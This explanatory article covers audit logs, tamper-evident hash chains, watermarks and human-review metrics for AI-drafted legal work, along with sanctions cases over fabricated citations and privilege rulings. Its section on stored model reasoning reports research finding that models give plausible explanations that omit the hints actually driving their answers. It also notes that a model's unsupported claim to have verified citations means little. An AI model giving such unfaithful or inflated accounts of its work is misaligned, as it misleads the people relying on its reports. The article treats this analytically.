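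*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log from which an organization can reconstruct a system's whole history, from the data used to train the model through model selection, adaptation, testing, deployment and monitoring. At each stage, the log records technical events and human decisions, namely approvals, waivers of normal controls and attestations. Each decision has a named owner and a reason. In the paper's example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators need to know which version customers were using and who approved it.

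The proposed architecture has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to existing software write an entry whenever an event occurs, such as a new deployment. The storage layer keeps the entries in a file or database that accepts additions but no changes. The use layer lets auditors search the entries, check them for tampering and export a selection. All entries share 11 fields, including the time, the actor and the identity of the model, plus an optional signature.

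A law firm that buys its drafting tool holds only the last part of this history, because the vendor has the training and testing records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a vendor could publish signed references to its own entries, along with a few non-sensitive details. The firm's auditor could then confirm that the two logs fit together without reading the vendor's confidential information. This remains a proposal, and their open-source Python library implements a smaller part of the design. The library records training runs, datasets and requests to a model, lets managers enter approvals from a command line, and checks the log for alterations.

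The library shows that such a log can be built, but the paper doesn't test whether it helps anyone investigate an error. The bank's chatbot and a second example, an assistant that drafts doctors' notes, are hypothetical. The library has no ready-made entry for a user's edits to a draft, although a developer could add one with its general-purpose logger.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) instead traces a single conclusion back through the steps that produced it. The library has six types of event: sources, retrievals, data transformations, model inferences, decisions and attestations by human reviewers. Each entry links to the entries it depends on, as in the last column of the memorandum's log. A reviewer who selects the conclusion that the client can sue would see, in order, the model's output, the search behind it and the sources that the search selected.

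These links join whole events, so they would show that the draft drew on six sources but not which sentence came from which source. Linking individual claims to sources requires other techniques. Nakrani measured speed and tamper detection but did not study whether reviewers reach better or faster judgements with the library.

*Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (Yamakawa, 2026) is the proposal written specifically for lawyers. It has separate event types for legal questions, document drafting and fact checks, and it records whether a lawyer approved, modified or rejected each output. It specifies the log's security in great detail, including how to encode each signature, but specifies the contents less fully. The common format leaves the "input" and "context" objects empty for developers to fill in, and it names no field for the model's version or the sources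 the tool retrieved. A log could probably follow the format without showing why *Dunn* was missing.

Yamakawa's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone may submit one, and an individual draft has no standing as a standard. According to the IETF's *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (2026), the draft has expired and no publication stream had taken it up. Kamimura (2026) submitted a separate draft of the general framework, *VAP Framework*, in July, and it expires on 22 January 2027. Both documents are proposals, so a vendor that advertises compliance with either is not showing that it meets an established standard.

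A formal standard is much closer. In June 2026, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* listed ISO/IEC 24970 as "under publication", with final production steps of up to seven weeks. DIN, the German standards body, already refers to a 2026 edition in *Artificial intelligence*, but StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed a final draft in September. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gave 14 June 2027 as the planned date for the separate step of adopting it as a European standard. The standard covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems of all kinds. Its published scope doesn't mention professional drafting, so firms will probably still have to decide for themselves how to record edits and source checks.

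### How a log exposes tampering

A firm facing sanctions has a motive to alter its log, so an outsider needs a way to tell whether anyone has changed it. All three designs rely on hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the common function SHA-256. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that matches a given hash.

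A hash beside each entry would not be enough, because whoever edits the entry could calculate a new hash for it. The solution is to make every entry include the hash of the entry before it:

- hash 1 = SHA-256(entry 1 + a starting value)
- hash 2 = SHA-256(entry 2 + hash 1)
- hash 3 = SHA-256(entry 3 + hash 2)

Each hash now depends on all earlier entries, so the entries form a hash chain. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented four-character hashes for readability. In this version of the story, the associate searched for *Brook*, found nothing and left it in the memorandum.

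| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool returns memorandum citing *Brook* | start | 3f9a |
| 2 | Associate searches for *Brook*: no result | 3f9a | 71c4 |
| 3 | Partner approves memorandum | 71c4 | b2e8 |

A year later, somebody at the firm changes entry 2 to read "case found". An auditor recalculates the hash of entry 2 and gets 90d7. The log still contains the original hash, 71c4, so the auditor knows the entry has changed.

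A more careful forger would also replace 71c4 with 90d7 as entry 2's own hash. Entry 2 now looks sound, but entry 3 still lists 71c4 as the hash of the entry before it, so the two entries don't match. Correcting that changes the content of entry 3, so its own hash becomes 0c5d instead of b2e8. Once the forger writes in 0c5d, the chain has no visible fault.

So a chain on its own reveals tampering by someone who changes only some of the entries, but not by someone who controls the file and recalculates everything after the change. In Nakrani's largest speed test, recording 100,000 events took about 39 millionths of a second per event, so a program could rebuild that entire chain in about four seconds.

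The same limit applies to Nakrani's tampering tests. The test program edited an entry, swapped two entries, deleted one or inserted a forged one, with 500 trials of each, and the library detected all 2,000 changes. But the paper's threat model excludes a forger who rebuilds the chain, so the tests confirm that the code works as designed but provide little evidence of whether it would detect tampering by a determined insider. Nakrani acknowledges this and describes the experiment as validation.

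Removing entries from the end is even easier. If the forger deletes entry 3, the partner's approval disappears and the first two entries still link correctly. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but for a plain chain this works only if the auditor knows the correct number of entries or the last hash from another source.

#### Outside timestamps and Merkle trees

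The firm can fix both weaknesses by sending the latest hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time, signs the combination and returns it. A forger cannot then change the signed hash without detection. The service sees only the hash, so it learns nothing about the client. If the service signed b2e8 on 3 November, the firm cannot later pass off a chain that ends in 0c5d as the original. It also cannot hide the removal of entry 3, because the shortened chain would end in 71c4.

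A Merkle tree lets a firm timestamp many entries at once and later prove that one of them was among them, without showing the rest. With four entries, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together. Finally it combines those two hashes into a single one, the root, and has the root timestamped:

- left = SHA-256(hash 1 + hash 2)
- right = SHA-256(hash 3 + hash 4)
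- root = SHA-256(left + right)

To prove that entry 3 belonged to the batch, the firm hands over entry 3, hash 4 and the left-hand hash. The auditor calculates hash 3 from entry 3, combines it with hash 4 to get the right-hand hash, and combines that with the left-hand hash. If the result equals the timestamped root, entry 3 has not changed since the timestamp. For a batch of 1,000 entries, the firm hands over at most ten hashes. This suits lawyers, who may want to show a judge one search for *Brook* without revealing what the tool did for other clients that day.

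Yamakawa combines all these methods and adds a digital signature to every entry. Of the draft's three conformance levels, Bronze requires no outside timestamp, Silver requires one every day, and Gold requires one every hour. An insider can still rewrite recent entries unnoticed until the next timestamp, so daily timestamps would leave the associate's firm several hours to alter the morning's log.

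Most of this has not been implemented. The draft lists one implementation, a legal AI service from Yamakawa's own company, AILEX. The service reaches Bronze and has some experimental Silver features, but it does not yet have outside timestamps. According to the draft, nobody verified this information.

Small inconsistencies in such a specification can make an unaltered log fail inspection. Yamakawa gives two definitions of the data that go into each hash. The glossary leaves out the field that names the signature method, while the detailed instructions include it. Two programmers who followed different definitions would therefore get different hashes for the same entry. A standards process would probably catch this contradiction.

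#### Storing hashes instead of text

The record can also contain hashes in place of confidential material. AuditWeave can store the hash of a source document without the document itself, and Yamakawa's legal profile does the same for prompts and outputs. If somebody later produces a document, an auditor can hash it and check whether it is exactly the one the tool used.

But a hash can't be turned back into text. If the firm has deleted the memorandum and kept only its hash, it can use the log to prove that a memorandum existed at 09:12, but not to show the client what it said. Hashing also protects short, predictable items poorly. Anyone could hash every possible bar registration number and look for a match, so Yamakawa mixes a secret value into hashes of case numbers, names and registration numbers.

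### False and missing entries

An intact chain proves only that nobody has altered the entries since the software wrote them. If the vendor's software reports the wrong model version, or the associate approves the memorandum from the partner's computer, the chain will preserve the false entry. Nakrani states explicitly that the guarantee holds only if the software records events accurately.

Ojewale and colleagues note that even an accurate log can establish the order of events without showing that one caused another. In the memorandum's log, the model received a summary of *Carver* and then misdescribed the case, but it might have made the same mistake with the full opinion.

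Events that were never logged are harder to deal with. Suppose the associate asked the tool the same question three times. Two drafts concluded that the claim was out of time, and she used the third, which concluded that the client could sue. Anyone judging her advice would want to see all three drafts, but the firm might prefer to show only that one.

Yamakawa's answer is a completeness rule. The software writes one entry when a user makes a request and another when the request ends, and every attempt must have exactly one outcome:

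attempts = responses + refusals + errors

The number of logged attempts must equal the number of logged outcomes, counted separately for legal questions, drafted documents and fact checks. If the firm made three drafting attempts and removed one unwelcome draft from the log, the log would show three attempts but only two outcomes, and an auditor would know that something was missing. Each outcome must also identify the attempt it belongs to. Otherwise, an attempt with two outcomes could offset an attempt with none, and the totals would still match.

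The rule does not help if both an attempt and its outcome are missing. If the software never recorded the second request or its answer, the log has two attempts and two outcomes, so it balances. The same happens if the associate uses a chatbot on her own phone. An insider could also record a false error in place of a real answer. Yamakawa acknowledges both this substitution and the suppression of entries before they receive a timestamp, and suggests comparing the log with other records, such as the web server's list of requests. That comparison is useful only if the same insider does not control both records.

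The draft's time limit for producing an outcome may also cause trouble. The default is 60 seconds and the maximum is 300, after which an auditor should treat a missing outcome as a violation. A tool that spends ten minutes on a research task would break the rule while working normally. The software may instead write a timeout error, but then the real answer would arrive as a second outcome.

The rule does not cover reviews by lawyers, so the totals would balance even if no lawyer had looked at any of the three drafts. Yamakawa tracks reviews with separate measures, which raise questions about how much a recorded approval is worth.

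### Why a log may not reproduce the output

Running the associate's request again to see whether the tool still invents *Brook* would prove little. A language model writes a piece of a word at a time, usually picking each piece at random from several likely options. It could invent *Brook* in one run out of ten, so a second run that doesn't invent the case would still be consistent with the associate's account.

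Users can often reduce the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely option every time, but this does not guarantee the same text. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He (2025) sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The number of requests in the batch affects the order of the computer's arithmetic and therefore the rounding, and a tiny difference in rounding can change which word the model chooses. After rewriting the relevant code, He's team got 1,000 identical answers, but a law firm that rents its tool from a vendor can't make that change itself.

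Ojewale and colleagues note that vendors may keep patching or retraining a model after deployment, and may do so without changing the product's name. A log that contains only "tool version 4.2" could therefore refer to several models. The log should include the most precise model identifier the provider supplies with each answer, although this will not help to rerun the request once the provider has retired that model.

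The database changes as well. A year later, the same search might rank *Dunn* third because the provider has improved its search engine, or return a newer decision that overrules it. The firm would then be testing a different set of sources.

For these reasons, a firm that wants to know what the associate saw should keep the output and the retrieved passages rather than rely on recreating them from the settings. If the old model is still available, the firm could also rerun the request 100 times with the stored passages to estimate how often the tool invents a case.

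### Marks in the text or file

One way to meet the EU's duty to mark AI-generated text is to put a label in the file's metadata, the hidden information that also includes the author's name and the date. The label records provenance in the document itself, but it can be lost. If the associate copies the memorandum from the tool's window and pastes it into the firm's template, the label is usually lost because it is attached to the file rather than the text. Many law firms also strip metadata from documents before sending them out, to avoid revealing confidential comments or earlier drafts.

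Another way is to place a statistical pattern, or watermark, in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) describes a method that uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" one. The software makes the model more likely to choose green words, without readers noticing, and a detector that has the lists counts the green words.

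Suppose the lists are of equal size and the model writes a 200-word passage with 140 green words. Chance alone would produce about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the passage is 5.7 standard deviations above chance. The threshold in the paper's main example is 4. If the associate then replaces half the words with her own, about 70 of the original green words remain, and about 50 of her new words are green by chance. The total of 120 is 2.8 standard deviations above chance, so the detector no longer reports a watermark. The real figure would be lower, because each replaced word also changes the lists for the next word.

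Legal text is a difficult case even before anyone edits it, because the software can influence the model's choice of words only where several would do, and there is only one correct way to quote a statute or cite *Adams*.

The log is a better place for provenance because editing the document does not erase it. However, the log identifies the memorandum by its hash, which changes if even one comma does. If the associate edits version 2 outside the tool and sends the result to the client, the log will not contain the hash of the document the client received. The firm therefore has to record each saved version, including the one it sends.

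### Should the firm keep the model's reasoning?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text may leave out what actually determined the answer, so storing it in the record may not explain an error.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models chose A more often and gave plausible reasons for wrong answers, but almost never mentioned the pattern. In tests of this and other sources of bias, accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

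Newer models trained to reason at length did somewhat better in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers added hints about the answer to the questions and looked at cases where the hint had evidently changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

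Evidence also suggests that written reasoning is more informative on hard problems. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organization that tests AI systems, repeated this kind of experiment with hints that took work to use. When a model had to work through the hint in writing, its reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the hint. A long calculation is hard to do without writing some of it down, whereas a simple hint can influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning.

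None of these experiments involved legal memoranda, and the models are now at least a year old, but the results suggest how to read the reasoning behind the associate's draft. If the reasoning mentions *Dunn* and dismisses it as irrelevant, the firm knows that the model considered the case, and it has a good lead to follow. If the reasoning doesn't mention *Dunn*, the firm should look at the retrieval entry, which shows directly that the case never reached the model. A statement such as "I have verified all citations" isn't evidence that the model checked them unless the log contains the searches.

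It is reasonable to store the model's reasoning if the firm can protect it as carefully as the rest of the client's file. The log should label the reasoning as model output and keep it separate from the entries for searches and source checks. It should also note whether the text is complete, because some providers supply only a summary, which is an even less direct record of the model's computation than the full text.

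## Can a record show that someone checked the output?

A model's claim that it has verified its citations is weak evidence without logged searches, and much the same is true of a person's claim. In the memorandum's log, the partner approved version 2 at 11:58. A client who saw that entry might conclude that she approved the text, that she examined it, and that her examination would have caught a serious error. The entry is good evidence that she approved the text, if she was the one at her computer. It does not show whether she examined it, and the log shows that nobody opened a source between the associate's last edit and the approval. If she did examine the memorandum, her examination was inadequate, because the approved version still misdescribes *Carver* and omits *Dunn*.

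Judges who sanction lawyers over invented cases often have to work out which of these things happened.

### Signatures on unread briefs

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a dispute over legal fees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides cited cases that do not exist. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who prepared the briefs with AI and a local lawyer whose electronic signature also appeared on them. Judge Sharion Aycock fined each of the four lawyers between $1,000 and $3,500 and removed them from the case. She also barred the two out-of-state lawyers from appearing in her district for two years.

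The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm whose policy required lawyers to verify the output of its AI research tool independently, but she checked none of it. By her first account, the vendor had built the tool for the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. Aycock reasoned that a partner who ignored her own firm's safeguard must have known the risk, and counted this towards a finding of bad faith.

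The two local lawyers' signatures look the same on the court's docket, although the lawyers reviewed their briefs to different degrees. The city's local lawyer did not see the two briefs bearing his signature before they were filed, and he did not review them when the court's automatic notice arrived. He had let his colleague sign earlier filings for him that he had not read, and she did so again. The other side's local lawyer saw drafts and discussed their substance but did not check the citations.

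A list of every citation, showing who opened each case and when, would have had blanks beside the invented cases. The list could have changed the outcome if someone had refused to file until no blanks remained. The plaintiff's local lawyer did produce such a list, but only after the court had raised the problem. In it she analysed every citation in her side's filings, and she found a fake quotation and further misstatements of law. By then the list could count in her favour only as an attempt to correct the errors, because courts judge a lawyer's inquiry as of the moment of signing.

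### Several reviewers and no check

More reviewers do not necessarily mean more checking. In *Jordan v. CHA* (2025), the Chicago Housing Authority's lawyers at Goldberg Segalla challenged a $24 million verdict against the agency with a brief that cited an invented case. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* reports that the drafter, a partner with eleven years' experience, had used ChatGPT. She knew other partners would review her work, and they did, but lead counsel told the court he did not regard checking the cases as part of his final review.

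Firm policy required lawyers to "meticulously review" AI output. Several of the firm's lawyers, including the drafter, had published articles on the danger of using AI without verification. According to HeplerBroom's *Fake Law, Real Trouble*, the other side's own motion for sanctions included a quotation from ChatGPT that does not appear in the opinion the motion cited.

A sign-off sheet would have made this brief look unusually safe, since several partners could have signed it honestly after reading it for strategy or style. The firm needed a record that assigned the citation check to a named person. That might have prevented the filing and would have helped afterwards. Lead counsel argued that only one of the 58 cited cases was false, but the plaintiffs found fourteen places where the cited cases did not support the brief. The judge treated the lawyers' conduct after the errors came to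 light, including what they said about the extent of the errors, as the most serious part. He ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and the lawyer who signed the brief to pay $10,000, but did not sanction the drafter, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*.

### Reviews by software

A log can also record reviews that no person carried out. In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla considered a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. The lawyer, Steven Feldman, testified that he had run his arguments through an AI research tool, put the brief through an AI citation checker, and then had AI check it again. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

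Feldman suggested that the automated checks had introduced the errors. Failla found this incoherent and did not believe it. She also wrote that even if his account were entirely true, he would have broken the rules by citing cases he had not read. A log of the text before and after each check would have shown where the invented cases came from, but it would not have excused him.

It would not have protected his client either. After another defendant's lawyer pointed out the first batch of false citations, Feldman filed two more documents with false citations, one of them while he was waiting for a sanctions hearing. Failla entered a default judgment against the client. In October she ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had found the false citations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

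Three automated checks are weaker evidence if all three tools miss the same kinds of error. Williams cites a 2026 test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson in which AI systems looked for errors that the researchers had inserted into legal briefs. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The systems reliably detected cases that don't exist but were poor at detecting misdescribed ones. Sound tools should therefore have caught most of Feldman's fourteen, although his tools may have been older or worse than those in the test.

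### Descriptions of a usual process

A lawyer with no record of her checks can only describe what she did, or what she usually does. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* (2026), Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein ordered the lawyer Tricia Lindsay to describe in full how she had drafted two briefs that contained fabricated citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reprints much of his opinion. Lindsay described her "typical" process of manually comparing case names, docket numbers and citations with legal databases, but did not say that she had followed it for these briefs. She also never established where the invented cases had come from.

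Gorenstein concluded that she had used AI and had not checked the result, since a manual check would have exposed the citation errors at once. He fined her $2,500. His finding of bad faith rested partly on her failure to explain the errors, so a search history would have changed the outcome only if it had helped her explain them. A history showing no searches would have confirmed his conclusion.

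He could draw that inference because looking up an invented case almost always exposes it. If Lindsay had instead misread a real opinion or missed a binding one, she could have made that error whether she checked carefully, carelessly or not at all. A record of which opinions she opened would then have been much more useful, because the brief alone could not have shown whether she had checked.

Records of how an error arose seldom decide whether a lawyer broke the rules. According to the official summary of *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a decision by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, the violation happens when the lawyer signs and files the document, and it generally doesn't matter how the false case got into the draft. Such records matter more for the penalty, because judges punish evasive lawyers more harshly than candid ones.

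### Williams's argument: procedure in place of evidence

Williams thinks even careful lawyers lack the information they need to decide how much to check. They would need to know how often their tool fails at the task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Hardly anyone has measured these things for legal drafting, so courts and bar associations have prescribed what they can document, such as policies, training, small pilot tests and human review. Williams calls this a category error, because a record that a procedure took place doesn't show how well it works.

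New York's state bar association acknowledges in its ethics guidelines that independent benchmarks are unavailable, but it still tells lawyers to vet tools for reliability. A New York guide for legal aid organizations calls for each one to define its own error rates. That leaves the organizations with the least money and expertise to do the measuring, each from scratch.

He also uses *Withers*, where the firm's policy required lawyers to verify but did not specify how much. This is a weak example because the lawyer verified nothing. An error rate would not have helped her, though a colleague who enforced the policy might have. The argument fits the memorandum better, because the associate looked up two of the three cited cases and neither she nor the partner had any figures for judging whether that was enough.

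A lawyer can look up every citation in a brief without knowing an error rate, and Williams accepts that citation checking is a well-defined task with adequate tools. Error rates matter when a full check is too expensive and the lawyer has to choose what to leave out. A signature also makes a particular person responsible, which statistics cannot do, and that gives her a reason to check.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) takes this last point further, arguing that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because sanctions and malpractice claims have made it more expensive not to. Its evidence is sanctions and court orders, not observations of lawyers at work. One of the drafters in *Withers* is a counterexample, since she filed two more documents with invented authorities in another court about two months after her sanctions hearing. But she is one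 lawyer, and the recent fall in documented cases is consistent with some deterrence, although Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better tools.

It is also unclear how soon courts could have anything better. Williams cites a New York judge, Gerald Lebovits, who concluded that courts now have only draft histories, metadata and prompt logs as evidence. Williams's own model for something better is the software that lawyers use to find relevant documents in large collections before trial. Courts have accepted it for over a decade based on measured error rates. But the collection in those searches is fixed, and people can label a sample of it at reasonable cost. Williams acknowledges that drafting has neither advantage.

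### Does checking use up the time saved?

A lawyer who checks everything may save little time. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that every gain in efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand, so that the net value to lawyers is often negligible. In simple terms:

time saved = time to do the work by hand − (time to use the tool + time to check its output)

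Suppose the memorandum would take the associate five hours by hand, three for research and two for writing. With the tool, she spends half an hour writing the request and editing the draft, and an hour reading the cited cases, so she saves three and a half hours. If she also repeats the three hours of research to see whether anything is missing, she saves only half an hour.

Yuvaraj presents the idea as a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). In his paper's conclusion, which Above the Law quotes, he is more confident and calls the net value of AI to legal practice "grossly overestimated". Law Journal Newsletters (2026) offers a narrower version, in which checking takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work.

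The main rebuttal, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), starts from the fact that lawyers already check what junior colleagues write. If a partner would have spent an hour checking a memorandum written without AI, that hour should not be counted against AI. The critique also argues that editing a mediocre draft is faster than starting from a blank page, that Yuvaraj judged AI largely by general chatbots that no lawyer should use for research, and that he discussed lawyers who never go to court in only one paragraph. It fairly objects that he had no time-and-motion data, but it has no timings of its own.

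A reader commented under the article that a lawyer can waste a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist, which textbooks and older research tools don't cause, and that what AI leaves out is as much of a burden as what it puts in. This is probably the best defence of the paradox. A junior who did the research herself might have found *Dunn*, so the partner could reasonably check her memorandum without repeating the research. When the tool does the research, nobody at the firm has seen what it left out.

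The paradox also affects how far to trust a reviewer record. The associate saves the most time by approving the draft without checking it, and she has a strong incentive to do so if the record will look the same either way.

### What the usual measures show

Firms can calculate several measures of review from their logs. All of them are easy to satisfy without real checking.

| Measure | What it shows | How to satisfy it without checking |
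|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | Someone using the reviewer's account approved this version | Click "approve", or let a colleague do it |
| Time on page | The document was open on a screen | Leave it open during lunch |
| Sources opened | Someone opened the cited case | Open every link and close it again |
| Edits made | Someone changed the text | Fix the commas and leave the misdescribed ruling |
| Share of outputs reviewed | How many outputs have a recorded review | Approve the whole batch at once |
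| Acceptance rate | How often reviewers left the output unchanged | Make small changes to avoid looking lenient, or none to make the tool look good |

The acceptance rate is especially hard to interpret. As Williams notes, a high rate may mean that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient.

These measures can also make good reviewers look bad. A specialist who has argued *Adams* in court doesn't need to open it again, and forty seconds may be plenty for a two-line email. If the firm rewards long reviews, people will keep documents open longer, whether or not they check them more carefully.

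Records are more useful for showing that a check did not happen than for showing that it did. If a partner approved four pages of legal argument in twenty seconds, she did not read them closely at that sitting. Evidence that a check did happen is most convincing when several entries fit together. Suppose an associate opened a cited case, stayed on the relevant page for six minutes and then corrected the draft's sentence about the ruling. She could fake that sequence, but faking it would take almost as much work as checking. However, a draft with no errors gives a careful reviewer nothing to correct, so her record may look just like a careless reviewer's.

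### Coverage and the catch rate

None of these measures shows how many errors get through, which is what matters most to a client. Suppose a firm produces 200 AI-drafted memoranda in a year and a lawyer reviews every one. Twenty contain one error each, and the lawyer catches 12 of those errors, so eight get through.

- coverage = 200 reviewed ÷ 200 produced = 100%
- catch rate = 12 caught ÷ 20 errors = 60%
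- errors that pass = 20 − 12 = 8

The firm can truthfully tell clients that a lawyer reviews everything, even though eight clients receive a memorandum with an error in it. The acceptance rate doesn't show how many errors the reviewer missed. If she changes only the 12 memoranda in which she finds errors, she accepts 188 out of 200, or 94%. The rate would be the same if only those 12 had contained errors, or if 112 had and she had missed 100 of them.

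The firm's log contains the 200 reviews and the 12 corrections, but not the number 20, because the firm doesn't know about the errors its reviewers missed. It has to estimate that number another way to calculate the catch rate.

#### Planted errors

The firm can test the reviewer by planting errors in her work, much as airport security tests its staff by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Suppose it adds 40 memoranda to her queue, each with one planted error, and she catches 24. Her estimated catch rate is 24 ÷ 40, or 60%. If she caught 12 real errors at that rate, there were probably about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 in total, so she missed about eight.

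The estimate is rough because, with only 40 trials, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 43% to 75%, which would mean that between 4 and 16 errors had passed. A more precise estimate would need more planted errors, which take a lot of work. Someone who knows the law has to write them convincingly, and if each review takes half an hour, the reviewer spends 20 hours on 40 memoranda that no client will see. The firm also has to ensure that none of them reaches a client, so old drafts from closed matters are safer to use than live documents.

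The result also depends on which errors the firm plants. Invented cases are easy to write and easy to catch, so a test made up of them would exaggerate how well the reviewer catches misdescribed rulings. A separate catch rate for each kind of error is better, although it requires more tests. If the reviewer suspects a test, she will probably work more carefully than usual, and the estimate will be too high. The firm would need to repeat the tests after a major update to the tool, since the new version may make different mistakes.

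#### A second blind review

Alternatively, a second lawyer can review the same 200 memoranda without seeing what the first one changed. Suppose she finds 10 errors, 6 of which the first reviewer also found. This again suggests that the first reviewer caught about 60% of the errors, and that there were about 20 in total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

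This method uses real errors and finds some of them. Together, the two reviewers caught 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so only about four remain. But at half an hour per memorandum, the second review takes 100 hours. Reviewing a sample takes less time but gives the firm much less information. A random sample of 50 memoranda would contain only about five errors, and even if the firm somehow knew that the first reviewer had caught three of them, her true catch rate could be anything from about 15% to 95%.

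The calculation also assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder for the other to find than any other error. Suppose instead that 12 of the 20 errors are obvious and 8 are very subtle, and both reviewers catch only the obvious ones. Their findings match, so the firm calculates a catch rate of 100% even though both reviewers missed eight errors. Two lawyers with the same training who read the same fluent draft may well miss the same errors, so the firm should treat the calculated rate as an upper estimate.

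### Omitted authorities

Neither method, as described so far, counts omissions like *Dunn*, because someone who reads only the draft usually cannot tell what is missing. The total of 20 therefore covers only errors that a reader can find in the draft. The firm could plant an omission by deleting the controlling decision from a sound memorandum, but that would mostly test whether the reviewer remembered the decision or redid the research herself.

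To estimate how often the tool leaves out something important, the firm has to give another lawyer the client's question without the draft, then compare what she finds with the draft. At three hours each, this would take 600 hours for all 200 memoranda, or 60 hours for a random 20. If two of the 20 lacked a controlling decision, the estimate would be 10%, with a plausible range from about 1% to 32%. The firm would know it has a problem, but not how big it is. The other lawyer may also miss a decision, in which case the estimate would be too low.

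If the firm's log includes all the search results, a lawyer who knows the area could catch some omissions more quickly by spending a few minutes on the cases that the memorandum's tool found but did not pass to the model. She would see *Dunn* among them, but she would not find a decision that the search had missed.

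## Who can obtain the record, and how long should it be kept?

A second lawyer could use the search results to find *Dunn*, but an unhappy client could also use them to help prove that the firm's tool had found the decision and nobody had looked at it. Outsiders may want the memorandum's log too. If the client brings his claim, for example, the log would show the defendant that the client's own lawyers had wondered whether the claim was out of time.

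Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) describes an AI chat log in an opponent's hands as a "candid, time-stamped record of theories considered and abandoned". The firm could avoid the risk of handing over such a record by keeping no logs, but the associate would then lose her proof that she had looked up *Brook*. Before deciding whether to keep logs, the firm needs to know who could force it to hand one over and when it may delete one.

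### Privilege, work product and the duty to preserve

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege and the work product doctrine limit what a party has to hand over.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Suppose the client's note to the associate says that he discovered his loss in March 2021. The defendant normally can't demand the note, but can ask the client under oath when he discovered the loss. The privilege belongs to the client, who usually loses it if he shows the communication to an outsider.

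Work product is material that someone prepares because of a current or expected lawsuit. An opponent can obtain factual work product by showing that they have a substantial need for it and cannot get an equivalent without undue hardship. Opinion work product, which reveals a lawyer's thinking, has "near-absolute" protection, according to Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026). Work-product protection is also harder to lose than privilege. Showing the material to an outsider ends the protection only if the outsider is an adversary or is likely to pass it to one.

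Anyone who expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence, including evidence that would hurt them. Organizations usually do this through a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting certain material. A hold may need to cover documents that the firm believes are privileged, because a judge may have to read them to decide whether they are.

English law has similar protections, but the rulings below are all American.

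### United States v. Heppner

In October 2025 a grand jury in Manhattan indicted Bradley Heppner, a company executive, on charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Heppner had used Claude after he received a subpoena and knew he was a target of the investigation. He typed in information that included things he had learned from his lawyers, and produced reports on his possible defence. He later shared the reports with his lawyers, who conceded that they had not asked him to do any of this.

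In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither protection applied. He gave three reasons for rejecting attorney-client privilege:

- Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough by itself to defeat the claim.
- The exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train Claude on what users typed and to disclose their data to third parties, including regulators.
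- Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, which tells users that it can't give any. Rakoff thought this point "perhaps presents a closer call", because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them.

The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers. Rakoff added in a footnote that even if some of what Heppner typed had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. This footnote should worry clients most, because many will be tempted to paste a lawyer's email into a chatbot and ask what it means.

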